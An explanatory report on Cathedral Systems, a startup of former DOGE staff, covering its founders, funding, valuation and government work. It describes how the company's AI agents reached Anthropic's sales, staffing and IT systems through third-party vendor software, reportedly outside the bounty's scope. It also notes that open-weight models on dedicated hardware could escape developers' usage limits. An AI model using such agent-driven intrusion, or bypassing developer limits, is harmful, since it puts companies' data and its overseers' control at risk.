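# Cathedral Systems, the AI cybersecurity company founded by former DOGE staff

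## What is Cathedral Systems?

Cathedral Systems, or Cathedral, is an American cybersecurity company founded in 2026 by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE): Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein. Kliger, previously chief data officer at the Pentagon, is chief executive. The company offers AI security tools to the US government and businesses. It became known in late October 2026, when the Washington Post reported that its AI software had got into internal business systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A week later, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defenses.

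Public descriptions of Cathedral's product have hardly been more specific than "AI security tools," the phrase used in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Post's story. Three months earlier, Jeans's Reuters report, *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*, gave a more military description, saying the startup wanted government contracts for AI-driven cyber operations against adversaries such as China. The two descriptions are compatible, since a firm can sell to both military and commercial customers. Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026) noted the day after Reuters broke the story that the company had not announced how it would reach its goals. It had also disclosed no revenue or contracts, according to TNW's *Four former DOGE staffers raised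 $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. OpenAI appears to be the only organization to have said publicly that it is working with Cathedral.

### From first report to OpenAI

Cathedral's public history is short, and all of it falls in 2026.

- June: Vanity Fair reported that former DOGE staff had started an AI company concerned with national security. The sum in the headline of an aggregator's summary, FeedBagel's *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup*, was the first public figure for its funding. Elez's part in the company was not yet public, and neither was its name.
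- 22 July: Reuters published the name, the fourth founder, the military plans and a larger sum, $160 million, at a valuation of $1.4 billion.
- October: Cathedral's researchers got into some of Anthropic's sales, staffing and IT systems by way of other vendors' software.
- 26 October: The Washington Post broke the story, having seen a draft of Cathedral's own report. Anthropic confirmed the access but accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its testing program, as Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, recounted the same day.
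- 2 November: OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would join its next "security sprint", a short, intensive effort to find and fix weaknesses across the company.

OpenAI was still planning the sprint when it made that announcement. As of early December, neither company appears to have published results from the sprint or confirmed that it has begun.

In July, Jeans reported only that Cathedral had launched "in recent months". *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Kliger's LinkedIn profile lists him at the Pentagon from December 2025 to April 2026. If those dates are right, he left the government about two months before the first press report on the company and about three months before it reached a billion-dollar valuation.

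### DOGE

DOGE was a cost-cutting body in Donald Trump's second term, and Elon Musk was its leading figure. It aimed to cut $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $7 trillion, according to Noah (2026) in *Why Did DOGE Exist?*, an openly hostile opinion column in The New Republic. Musk relied on young engineers whom DOGE placed inside government agencies. Farritor, for example, oversaw cuts at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, while Elez worked at the Treasury. More than 250,000 people left the federal workforce during the 2025 campaign, according to Jeans. Wright writes that DOGE pushed them out of their jobs, but the total presumably includes people who resigned or retired. DOGE closed the same year and claims to have saved taxpayers $215 billion. Noah argues that even if this figure is right, $135 billion should be subtracted from it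 because some of the cuts ended up raising spending. The federal budget grew by 6 percent, to $7.4 trillion, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. This does not settle how much DOGE saved, since a budget can grow while particular programs shrink, but the total is nowhere near the $2 trillion reduction DOGE aimed for.

Security specialists were among DOGE's earliest critics. In February 2025, weeks into the new administration, experts said in *Cybersecurity, government experts are aghast at security failures in DOGE takeover* (Johnson, 2025) that Musk's people were taking over key federal systems in disregard of decades of laws, regulations and procedures. Their criticism was of the organization and isn't evidence of how good any one of Cathedral's founders is at security work. Cathedral is one of a small group of companies with DOGE alumni. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital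 firm that co-led Cathedral's funding, also led an investment in Special, whose DOGE-trained team wants to bring the same style of cost-cutting to corporations. *One of DOGE’s Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup* covers a defense company headed by another DOGE engineer.

### The security terms, by way of a small hotel

Most of the argument about Cathedral turns on a handful of terms, and a small hotel is enough to explain them.

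A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. It is like a latch on the hotel's pantry window that does not catch, so anyone can push the window open and climb in. Many real vulnerabilities are mistakes in setup, like a good lock that the night porter leaves open.

The owner would rather hear about the window from a friendly stranger than from a burglar, so she posts a notice offering $200 to anyone who finds a way in and reports it to her. This is a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities under published rules. (Rewards in the AI business are larger. Wright mentions that OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025.) The rules set the *scope*, meaning the places a visitor may try and the methods they may use. For example, they might let visitors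 try the doors and windows but not enter occupied rooms, and require anyone who gets inside to stop and come to the front desk.

A security vulnerability can be real even if the person who found it broke the rules. Much of the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic involves this distinction. Anthropic closed the route that Cathedral had found, which suggests the vulnerability was real, but its security lead, Logan Graham, called the approach "unusual and out of scope".

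*Third-party business software* means products from outside vendors that a company uses for sales, staffing, messaging and similar work. These products need some access to the company's data to be useful, so a company with strong security of its own can still lose data if a vendor's security is weak. According to Anthropic, something like this happened to it. A spokesperson said that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to tools from other vendors, 凤凰网 reported.

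The laundry also shows why scope is hard to define. The owner can use her notice to invite strangers to test her own windows, but it is much less clear that she can invite them to search the laundry's drawers, because she doesn't own those.

The last term, *AI agent*, means a language model that uses tools to pursue a given goal over many steps, with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot can answer a question about locks, but an agent at the hotel would walk round the building, try every handle and write down which doors opened. If it discovered that the laundry's key also fit the office, it would look in the office without being told to. According to Cathedral's draft report, the company's agents took under 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information at Anthropic. That figure evidently excludes the days of failed attempts that Anthropic described.

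### Testing and operations

People in cybersecurity use "offensive" for two activities that involve similar technical work but differ in nearly every other way, and Cathedral has links to both.

*Offensive testing*, also called red teaming or penetration testing, means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The permission can be a contract that names the systems and dates, or the looser permission that a bug bounty gives to anyone who accepts its rules. The tester reports the weaknesses to the owner, who fixes them.

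An *offensive cyber operation* means breaking into or disrupting an adversary's systems without permission. A private American company can lawfully do this only under government authority. Security testers report the flaws they find so that someone can repair them, but offensive operators keep flaws secret because they are useful only as long as the target doesn't know about them.

For Cathedral as a tester, the evidence is good. Anthropic has confirmed that the company's researchers reached its systems, and OpenAI has put its own name to the partnership. (Whether the Anthropic work stayed inside the permission on offer is the disputed part, and "testing" is the right word for it only to the extent that it did.)

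The evidence for operations is much weaker. Two unnamed sources told Jeans that the company planned to seek government contracts for cyber operations, with both offensive and defensive capabilities, "against U.S. adversaries such as China." Given that target, "offensive" probably means more than testing. Nothing public shows that Cathedral has won such a contract or carried out such an operation, and Jeans's account leaves open whether its staff would break into systems themselves or supply tools and computing power to military personnel who do.

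### What Cathedral publishes

Cathedral Systems has said very little about itself publicly. When Wright looked in early November, its website showed only the company's name in white text on a black screen. Its X profile had no posts or logo, only the description "Securing critical American infrastructure." A spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters in July and to the Washington Post in October. Press reports call the company Cathedral, as does the body of OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement's summary line uses "Cathedral Systems."

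Cathedral's own words have mostly reached the public through others. The Post quoted passages from its draft report on Anthropic, and OpenAI's announcement includes a statement from Kliger praising OpenAI for working with outside security firms. Cathedral had something to gain from both, since the quoted passages present its discovery as a warning to every American company and Kliger was praising a partner.

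An account of Cathedral therefore has to rely on what interested parties say about each other. Anthropic has reason to play down the break-in, and Cathedral to exaggerate it. The facts they agree on, such as that researchers got into part of Anthropic's business systems, are among the most reliable in this story. One outsider, Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, has also commented on the draft report under his own name. He reviewed it at the Post's request and judged that the researchers had found significant problems.

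Jeans relied on three unnamed sources for the size of the funding round and two for the company's military plans, and readers cannot tell whether any of them stood to benefit from the story. Later coverage can make these claims look better supported than they are. A day after Reuters, TNW reported the plan to seek contracts for offensive operations as fact, without mentioning sources. Many articles have also repeated the $1.4 billion figure, but repetitions that trace back to Reuters add no evidence for it.

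The sources on the founders' earlier lives are court and press reports from the DOGE period and LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. Wright found many Jack Steins on LinkedIn but could not immediately connect any of them to Cathedral.

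## Who founded Cathedral, and what had they done before?

Cathedral's founders were all in their early or mid-twenties when they worked for DOGE. Three had backgrounds in software, and the fourth, Jack Stein, had probably come from investment banking. The fullest account of their assignments is *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew* (Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues, 2025), a list of DOGE staff that the news organization ProPublica updated through 2025. It draws on staff directories, court filings, LinkedIn profiles and people inside the agencies.

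| Founder | Age on the list | Agencies on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Kliger | 25 | Office of Personnel Management, Department of Agriculture, Internal Revenue Service, Agency for International Development (USAID), Federal Trade Commission, Voice of America, National Institutes of Health, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Luke Farritor | 23 | Departments of Energy, State, and Health and Human Services, National Science Foundation, Social Security Administration, USAID, National Institutes of Health, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services |
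| Marko Elez | 25 | Departments of the Treasury, Health and Human Services, Labor, Homeland Security and State, Social Security Administration, Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services |
| Jack Stein | 25 | General Services Administration (GSA) |

ProPublica's heading for the agencies, "Connected to", covers both people who had a formal job at an agency and people who were seen there, so a long row in the table doesn't mean deep access. The list also leaves out Kliger's time at the Pentagon and Farritor's at the GSA. None of the people on it answered ProPublica's requests for comment. A White House spokesperson said that the leaders of the effort were agency employees with appropriate security clearances who complied fully with federal law.

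### Gavin Kliger

Kliger's background is in building large data systems. He has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. His official biography, *Gavin Kliger*, from the U.S. Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), mentions jobs at LinkedIn and Databricks. He spent nearly five years at Databricks, which sells cloud software for storing and analyzing data, and became a senior software engineer. He later explained his move to government in an online essay titled "Why I gave up a seven-figure salary to save America".

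His main post under DOGE was senior adviser to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. He became more widely known through an email that staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency, received on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office. It said their Washington offices would be closed that day. Replies went to Kliger at a USAID address, so he had an account at the agency by then, but the email doesn't show who decided on the closure.

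Kliger then joined DOGE's team at the Pentagon. According to the Pentagon, he played a critical role in launching GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform, and also worked on a drone program. He was appointed chief data officer a day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In that job he was responsible for how the department organizes its data and for its main AI projects, which involved working with the leading AI companies.

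Kliger's start date in that post is unclear. Wright's dates, December 2025 to April 2026, come from Kliger's LinkedIn profile, but the Pentagon announced the appointment only on 6 March 2026, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026) reported that day. The trade site ExecutiveGov, citing the department's announcement, says his most recent job before it was on the Pentagon's DOGE team. Most likely he was doing some of the work before the Pentagon announced his title. This is consistent with DefenseScoop's statement that he would "continue to oversee" the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy.

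It is less clear when Kliger left. On 19 July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post analysis that still described him as chief data officer. Three days later Jeans wrote that he had held the job "until recently". The Post used court records and government documents, which can be out of date, while Kliger presumably knows when he left. He also has a reason to prefer the earlier date, since a July departure would mean he was starting a company while running the Pentagon's AI projects. April still seems more likely, in which case he held the announced title for eight weeks at most.

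Kliger's appointment revived a complaint about his social media posts. Reuters' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* reported that he had reposted the white supremacist Nick Fuentes and the self-described misogynist Andrew Tate. Kliger replied by email that it was "categorically untrue" to suggest he supported bigots, extremists or white supremacists.

### Luke Farritor

Farritor studied computer science at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and interned at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where he worked on Wi-Fi for its Starlink internet service and on launchpad software for its Starship rocket. His best-known work before DOGE was with the team that won the $700,000 grand prize in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public contest to read ancient scrolls that nobody could open.

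The scrolls come from Herculaneum, a Roman town that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. The heat charred the papyrus, which crumbles if anyone tries to unroll it, so the contestants worked from three-dimensional X-ray scans. They first used software to trace the rolled-up layers through a scan and flatten them into images. The writing was still almost invisible because the ink and the charred papyrus were both made of carbon. However, the ink had left a faint cracked texture on the surface. Contestants marked patches where they could see it, trained machine-learning models on those patches and ran the models over the rest of the scroll to look for more.

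In 2023 Farritor used a model to pick out the first whole word, the Greek for "purple". He then joined two other contestants, Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger, and in early 2024 they won the grand prize for recovering passages of a Greek philosophical work on pleasure. This was difficult, original work that other people could check, and it is good evidence that Farritor can get a model to find a weak signal in a lot of noise.

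In March 2024 he received a Thiel fellowship, a two-year program from the billionaire investor Peter Thiel that gives $100,000 to students who leave college to start something. Less than a year later he was working in government. ProPublica lists him as an "executive engineer" in the office of the health secretary, but he also helped close USAID. According to a profile excerpted by Longreads (2025), he was invited to an "urgent meeting" about the agency on 31 January 2025. Musk called USAID a criminal organization that weekend and later boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". One person in the profile had assumed that DOGE's young engineers were there to support more senior people, but came to think that "the generals had delegated everything to the foot soldiers".

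In spring 2025 Farritor gave up the time-limited status that most DOGE recruits had and became a regular GSA employee, according to internal records that reporters saw for NPR's *Elon Musk may be gone but DOGE isn't done* (2025). There is no firm date for his departure. Earlier in 2026, a WIRED survey of former DOGE staff, which Lambert reposted in *Where the DOGE Operatives Are Now*, listed Farritor and Elez among those whose whereabouts were unclear.

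### Marko Elez

Elez studied computer science at Rutgers, graduated in 2021, and went to work for Musk. He was an engineer at SpaceX for around three years and then at X, the social network, for about one. His LinkedIn profile also lists xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Wright.

He joined DOGE's team at the Treasury in January 2025 and resigned on 6 February, after the Wall Street Journal linked him to a pseudonymous X account with several racist posts. One, from September 2024, reportedly read "Normalize Indian hate." Vice President JD Vance and Trump spoke up for him, and Musk promised to bring him back, saying "To err is human, to forgive divine." By mid-March he was one of 10 DOGE workers at the Social Security Administration, according to Nolan (2025), in *A 25-year-old DOGE staffer violated Treasury policy by emailing unencrypted personal data*.

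WIRED (2025) reported that Elez was still describing himself as affiliated with the government or DOGE late in 2025, in an article that a party to a lawsuit filed in December. He must have left, or at least started something else, between then and July 2026, when Reuters named him as a founder of Cathedral.

### Ten days at the Treasury

Elez's time with the Treasury's payment systems is the best-documented episode in the founders' government careers, because 19 state attorneys general sued over DOGE's access and officials had to answer in court. The systems belong to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles payments for most of the federal government. Joseph Gioeli, a career civil servant and deputy commissioner at the bureau, gave its account under penalty of perjury in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025).

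- 28 January 2025: The bureau gave Elez a laptop and copies of the source code for three payment systems. He could edit the copies, but he had no way to put his changes into the working systems.
- 3 February: He received "read-only" access to the main payment system, meaning that he could look at data but not change it. He copied two USAID files to the laptop.
- 5 February: He connected to a second system, which agencies use mostly for large one-time payments, while database administrators supervised.
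- 6 February: Staff discovered that they had set up the previous day's access wrongly, so that Elez could have changed data as well as read it. They corrected the setting. He resigned the same day.

The bureau made the mistake on 5 February. Gioeli wrote that, as far as anyone there knew, Elez had never been aware of the extra permission, and that he had not logged in again after the supervised session. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the same access. Its report *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had changed data, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

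After Elez resigned, staff examined his account and laptop and found that he had emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet containing personal information to two officials at the GSA without approval. This broke the bureau's policy. According to Gioeli, security staff had also told Elez in person that no Treasury data could leave the laptop.

The bureau's chief privacy officer, David Ambrose, called the information "low-risk" in a court filing because the names did not come with Social Security numbers or birth dates. According to a letter to the Treasury that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, the data concerned foreign aid payments, and more than 350 people were potentially exposed. These accounts can both be true, since the people who received the spreadsheet worked for the government and there is no sign that it went any further.

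GAO criticized the bureau at least as much as the employee. It found that the bureau gave him the laptop without making sure that he agreed to the security rules, and without preventing data from leaving the bureau. He never completed the required security training or signed the Treasury's rules of behavior, Government Executive (2026) reported. GAO doesn't name him, but Government Executive matched him to Elez by the date of his resignation. Gioeli's statement that only Elez had direct access makes it unlikely that the employee was anyone else.

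This is hard to square with parts of Gioeli's account, which he gave five days after Elez left, with the review still under way. He described a laptop that blocked USB drives and cloud storage and alerted the bureau to attempts to transmit sensitive data. Whatever alerts it produced, staff appear to have learned of the spreadsheet only from the later examination. (The accounts also differ on how much Elez could see. GAO counted three payment systems whose data he could view, copy and print, while Gioeli described access to data in two and to the source code alone of a third.)

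The Treasury's inspector general published a separate audit in June 2026, which the Senate letter presents as backing GAO's findings. The first half of the audit's title is more favorable, but the full title of Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) ends with "but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist".

### The xAI key

KrebsOnSecurity, the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Elez accidentally published a private API key for xAI in July 2025. An API key is a string of characters that works much like a password for programs that use an online service, so anyone who finds one can usually do whatever its owner could. This one gave access to more than four dozen of xAI's language models.

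Programmers often leak keys, typically by leaving them in code they post publicly. Two months earlier, Krebs had reported that an xAI employee left a different key exposed for two months on GitHub, a site for sharing code. He was bothered that Elez, who had leaked this key, also had access to sensitive databases at Social Security, the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security. Krebs called the leak inadvertent, and the key gave access to xAI's models, not those databases.

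A second story from Krebs is weaker evidence against Elez. A whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board alleged that DOGE staff took gigabytes of data from the agency's case files in March 2025, and that accounts created for DOGE downloaded three bundles of code from GitHub. One bundle closely resembled a program Elez had published that January. The resemblance is a reason to ask him about it, but anyone can reuse published code, and the labor board isn't among the agencies that Asher-Schapiro and colleagues connect him to.

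### Jack Stein

Reuters named Stein as a founder of Cathedral and a former DOGE staffer, but little else has been confirmed about him or his role at the company.

A Jack Stein certainly worked for DOGE. In June 2025, ProPublica listed him at the GSA and, citing LinkedIn, gave his previous job as an investment banking associate at Salem Partners. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group strongly critical of DOGE, also lists the name in its *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026). According to NPR, Stein was one of a small crew at the GSA who were mainly responsible for getting DOGE into more than three dozen small organizations in and around the government. ProPublica reports that the U.S. Institute of Peace was one of the crew's targets.

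This is probably Cathedral's Jack Stein, but the match is based only on his name and his service in DOGE. The name is common, so the banking career in particular is provisional until Stein or the company confirms it. It is not known when he left government or what his job is at Cathedral.

### Security experience

None of the four founders is known to have held a cybersecurity job before Cathedral. ProPublica's list includes security experience for other people, such as Ryan Riedel, a network security engineer at SpaceX who had served in the U.S. Army Cyber Command, and Christopher Stanley, who ran security engineering at X. It includes nothing similar for Cathedral's founders.

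The founders do have skills relevant to Cathedral's product, which depends on AI agents. Building agents requires skill in software and machine learning, which Farritor has demonstrated publicly and Kliger and Elez worked in professionally. Some excellent security researchers also have no formal background in the field. The founders may have learned about the weaknesses of large organizations by working inside so many agencies, though that is a guess. They can also use the company's $160 million to hire people with the experience they lack. Cathedral has not said who else works there, so the founders' résumés are a poor guide to what the company can do.

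Elez's two mistakes bear on whether a client can trust the company with what it finds. A firm that tests defenses holds other people's passwords, private files and lists of unfixed flaws. Elez failed to protect that kind of material when he sent an unencrypted spreadsheet against instructions and when he published a live key. Neither mistake caused any known harm, both date from 2025, and they involve one of the four founders. Still, a prospective client could reasonably ask who at Cathedral can open the client's files and how the company would notice if one leaked.

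## Who invested in Cathedral, and what does the $1.4 billion valuation rest on?

Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led Cathedral's only known funding round. Both are venture capital firms, which invest pooled money in young companies in return for shares. Neither firm responded when Reuters asked about the deal in July, and neither appears to have publicly explained why it invested.

According to FeedBagel's summary, Margaux MacColl and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan reported in Vanity Fair in June that Kliger, Farritor and Stein were raising $130 million from the two firms. The summary gives no valuation. In July, Jeans reported that the company had closed the round "in recent weeks" with $160 million, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. No report explains the extra $30 million. Investors may have wanted more shares than the founders first offered, or $130 million may have been only an early target.

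Only two of Jeans's three unnamed sources for the round said that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had led it and taken board seats. A day later, Edwards (2026), in *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation*, attributed the board seats to all three sources.

In its October account of the Washington Post story, 凤凰网 says that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, sit on Cathedral's board. That fits what Jeans's two sources said. The same account attributes the $160 million and the $1.4 billion to PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals. PitchBook gathers some of its data from news reports, so it may have taken these figures from Reuters, in which case they wouldn't be independent confirmation.

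### How much of the company the investors got

A valuation can include the money that investors have just put in ("post-money") or leave it out ("pre-money"). If Cathedral's $1.4 billion is post-money, the investors got

$$\frac{160}{1400} \approx 11.4\%$$

of the company, which was worth $1.24 billion before their money arrived. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $1.56 billion afterwards and they got

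$$\frac{160}{1400 + 160} \approx 10.3\%.$$

No source specifies whether the $1.4 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. Press reports usually give the post-money figure, often without labeling it. For example, TNW's article on Cathedral mentions that the weapons maker Anduril raised $5 billion at a "$61 billion valuation", which the newsletter StrictlyVC describes as post-money. So 11.4% is the better guess, but only because of this convention. Both percentages also assume that the whole $160 million bought new shares at a single price.

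Either way, the new investors hold roughly a tenth of Cathedral between them, and the founders, employees and any earlier backers hold the rest. How they divide it is not public. The investors probably have more influence than a tenth suggests, because a company's board can usually replace its chief executive and they have at least two seats on it. (The size of the board isn't public either.)

### What a valuation measures

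A private company's valuation is the price per share that a few investors paid for a small part of it, multiplied by all its shares. Suppose Cathedral had 100 million shares after the round and investors paid $14 for each new one. Their $160 million would have bought about 11.4 million shares. Multiplying $14 by all 100 million shares gives $1.4 billion, but nobody has offered to buy the other 88.6 million at that price.

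The $1.4 billion valuation probably overstates what the company is worth, because venture investors usually get better shares than founders and employees. Under common terms, investors can take their money back first if the company is sold for a low price. If Cathedral had such terms and sold for $200 million, its investors could take $160 million, leaving $40 million for everyone else. The actual terms are not public.

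Valuation is different from revenue, which is what customers pay the company over a year. A startup can have a high valuation and no revenue because investors are paying for what it might become. An investor who gives a company a one-in-ten chance of being worth $20 billion, and otherwise expects it to fail, could value it at up to $2 billion before allowing for the wait and for the shares the company will sell later. By that reasoning, $1.4 billion isn't absurd for a company without customers, but it depends almost entirely on guesses about the future.

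### Connections or talent

TNW argued that Cathedral's valuation reflected "investor confidence in the team's government relationships" rather than the product's record. The company had disclosed no revenue or contracts, its planned customer was the US government, and Kliger had just left the Pentagon. One of Jeans's sources also stressed Cathedral's potential to win major government contracts. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was similarly suspicious of another DOGE engineer's company. He said in *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup* that it felt like "turning the government into a hacker house", where people spend a little time before leaving to build a startup that makes money from the experience.

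TNW did not quote any investor, though. It inferred the motive from the lack of a commercial record, but investors could just as well have been betting on the founders' ability.

There is also reason to doubt that these investors needed whatever access four engineers in their twenties could offer. Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*). Fortune (2026) describes his firm as closely aligned with the second Trump administration. The Justice Department has nonetheless been investigating the firm over seats on competing companies' boards. Maguire spent time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, during the transition, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk isn't the only tech leader*. Kliger could offer recent knowledge of how the Pentagon chooses and runs AI projects,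 which is narrower than access but perhaps more useful to these investors.

Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Special supports the same conclusion, because Special sells to corporations and would have limited use for connections in Washington. The firm seems to like DOGE alumni as founders even when the government isn't the customer. Its longtime investment in Databricks, Kliger's former employer, also gave it an ordinary way to find out how good he was.

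The founders have no known background in security, which weakens the case for talent. The best evidence that they could build a working product came only in October, when Cathedral said its agents had exploited flaws in Anthropic's business software, as Tangermann (2026) recounted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. That makes the investment look better in hindsight, but it can't have been the reason for it unless the investors saw private demonstrations that nobody has reported.

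### Other companies' prices

Three AI security companies that raised large sums later in 2026 give some idea of what the market was paying.

| Company | Raised in 2026 | Valuation | Age | Customers and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | $160 million, by July | $1.4 billion | Started in 2026 | Had disclosed none |
| Horizon3.ai | $250 million, August | More than $2 billion | Started in 2019 | More than 6,500 organizations; about $100 million a year |
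| Corma | $125 million, November | $1 billion | Came out of stealth in August 2026 | Reports demand from Fortune 500 companies; gives no revenue figure |
| Method Security | $140 million, December | $1.4 billion | Started in 2023 | Reports use by Fortune 100 companies and the US government; gives no revenue figure |

Horizon3.ai is the only one with a public revenue figure. Its software attacks customers' networks, then repeats the attack to check that the problem is fixed. Its customers include the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). Its annual recurring revenue, meaning a year's worth of its current subscriptions, had more than doubled. 中财网's *AI安全公司Horizon3获2.5亿融资 估值14个月翻3倍达20亿* (2026) puts last year's figure at nearly $100 million, while Blake's *Horizon3.ai Valuation Hits $2B After Series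 E Close* (2026) puts it at over $100 million. Investors therefore valued the company at about 20 times that revenue. At that ratio, a company valued at $1.4 billion would have about $70 million in annual recurring revenue. Cathedral was a few months old and is very unlikely to have had anything close to that.

Corma, which trains its own AI models for cyber defense, better supports the idea that investors were paying for talent in a hot market. Sequoia led its first announced round, of $60 million, and three months later the venture firm NEA led another that valued Corma at $1 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *Corma Series A*. Its customers work in fields such as healthcare, finance and energy, and nothing in Dina's account connects its founders to the Trump administration. Investors, including one of Cathedral's two, were evidently willing to value a very young AI security company at $1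 billion even though it had no political connections or published revenue. But Corma already had customers and a waiting list by then, according to its chief executive, Alon Pluda.

Cathedral's closest match is Method Security, which raised almost the same amount at the same valuation. It sells software that lets organizations attack their own systems, and it too works for the US government. Andreessen Horowitz had co-led its earlier funding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*). Method's founders also came partly from government, but they had worked there as cyber operators, doing the kind of work the company now sells. Method took about three years to reach the valuation that Cathedral got within months, and by then it had a product that its founders say large customers use.

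Demand for AI security probably rose between the two deals, which makes Cathedral look even more expensive. In October, a wave of serious software flaws and breaches known as "Black October" led several governments to issue warnings. Cathedral raised its money before the wave, and Method raised its money afterward.

These companies are not a fair sample of the field, since startups with huge valuations attract the most coverage. Hadrian, an Amsterdam company that also sells AI-driven offensive testing, raised $40 million in October, bringing its total to $65 million (Townsend, 2026, *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform*). Cathedral raised more than twice that total in its first known round.

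The market can explain why investors would value an AI security startup with no published revenue at a billion dollars, but not why they valued Cathedral above Corma and as highly as Method. Cathedral had no known customers, and its founders had no known security careers. Investors were probably drawn in large part by the prospect of government business. An unnamed official said in October that three federal agencies had signed contracts with the company, which suggests the prospect was real. Competition between investors to get in early could also have pushed up the price. Knowing the Pentagon gives a company that wants to sell to it both connections and expertise, but no public information shows how much investors valued each.

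### Why Cathedral wanted a data center

Some of the money may go to computing power. Two of Jeans's sources said Cathedral was looking to buy a data center or find a provider that would reserve capacity for its cyber operations. That is unusual for a startup a few months old, because most rent computers from a cloud company as needed.

AI agents use a lot of computing power. An agent that is looking for a way into a network has to run its model again at every step, taking in what it has found so far before it picks the next thing to try. Most of its attempts fail. A company that runs many agents at once, against many systems, multiplies that cost. Corma has had this problem on the defensive side. It increased its server capacity 24 times after August and still had customers waiting, and Pluda called getting enough capacity "one of our hardest problems". (Some of Corma's demand presumably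 comes from training its own models, which Cathedral isn't known to do.)

A general shortage would explain why Cathedral wanted more computers, but not why it wanted dedicated ones. Cyber Daily wrote that the computing power was for classified work. Jeans doesn't mention this, and Cyber Daily may have inferred it from the military plans, but it is plausible because classified data has to stay on systems the government has approved for it. A company planning offensive operations would also have good reason to keep its targets and unfixed vulnerabilities off shared machines.

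Dedicated computers could also free Cathedral from AI developers' rules. Developers restrict how customers may use their models for hacking and can cut off those who break the rules. Kliger had seen a dispute of this kind at the Pentagon, where he was involved in the legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its technology. A company with its own data center could run open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer could switch off. None of Jeans's sources gave this as a reason.

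Large AI data centers cost billions of dollars, so $160 million would buy a small one at best and leave little for salaries. A partnership with a provider seems more likely, though Cathedral has not announced one.

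## What work does Cathedral want from the US government, and what conflicts of interest arise?

Cathedral's only public statement of its aim is the line on its X profile, "Securing critical American infrastructure." Critical infrastructure is the government's term for systems the country can't do without, such as power grids, water supplies and banks. Private companies own most of it, so a firm with that aim could do well without federal contracts. But the plan Jeans reported in July, for both offensive and defensive operations against adversaries such as China, depended on government contracts.

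Securing American infrastructure and hacking foreign networks could be the same plan. Since 2018 the Pentagon has talked of "defending forward", which means going into foreign networks to stop attacks before they reach the US. A contractor that helped break into a Chinese hacking group's servers could honestly say it was securing American infrastructure. But the two kinds of work differ in who can permit them, since a water company can let a tester into its own network but not into one in China.

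The work made public since July, contracts for "cybersecurity work" and the partnership with OpenAI, is mostly defensive. This is only weak evidence against Jeans's account, because the government would almost certainly classify any offensive contract.

### Three unnamed agencies

The claim that Cathedral has federal customers comes from one senior Trump administration official, who spoke to the Washington Post anonymously. In 凤凰网's retelling, the official said that three agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with the company. Tangermann gives the number as "at least three". Neither account names the agencies or gives amounts or dates, so the contracts could range from small trials to large programs.

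The official was probably in a position to know, and would have gained little by inventing contracts that others could look for. But the official was also alarmed by how quickly Cathedral had got into Anthropic, and someone who thinks a company has exposed a national danger may exaggerate its standing.

Agencies have to report most unclassified contracts, which the government publishes in a database called USAspending, but Cathedral could have government work that doesn't appear there under its name. The Pentagon's contracts appear only after 90 days, so one signed in late October would not show up until January. Classified contracts don't appear at all, and if Cathedral is working under a larger contractor, the main entry carries the larger contractor's name.

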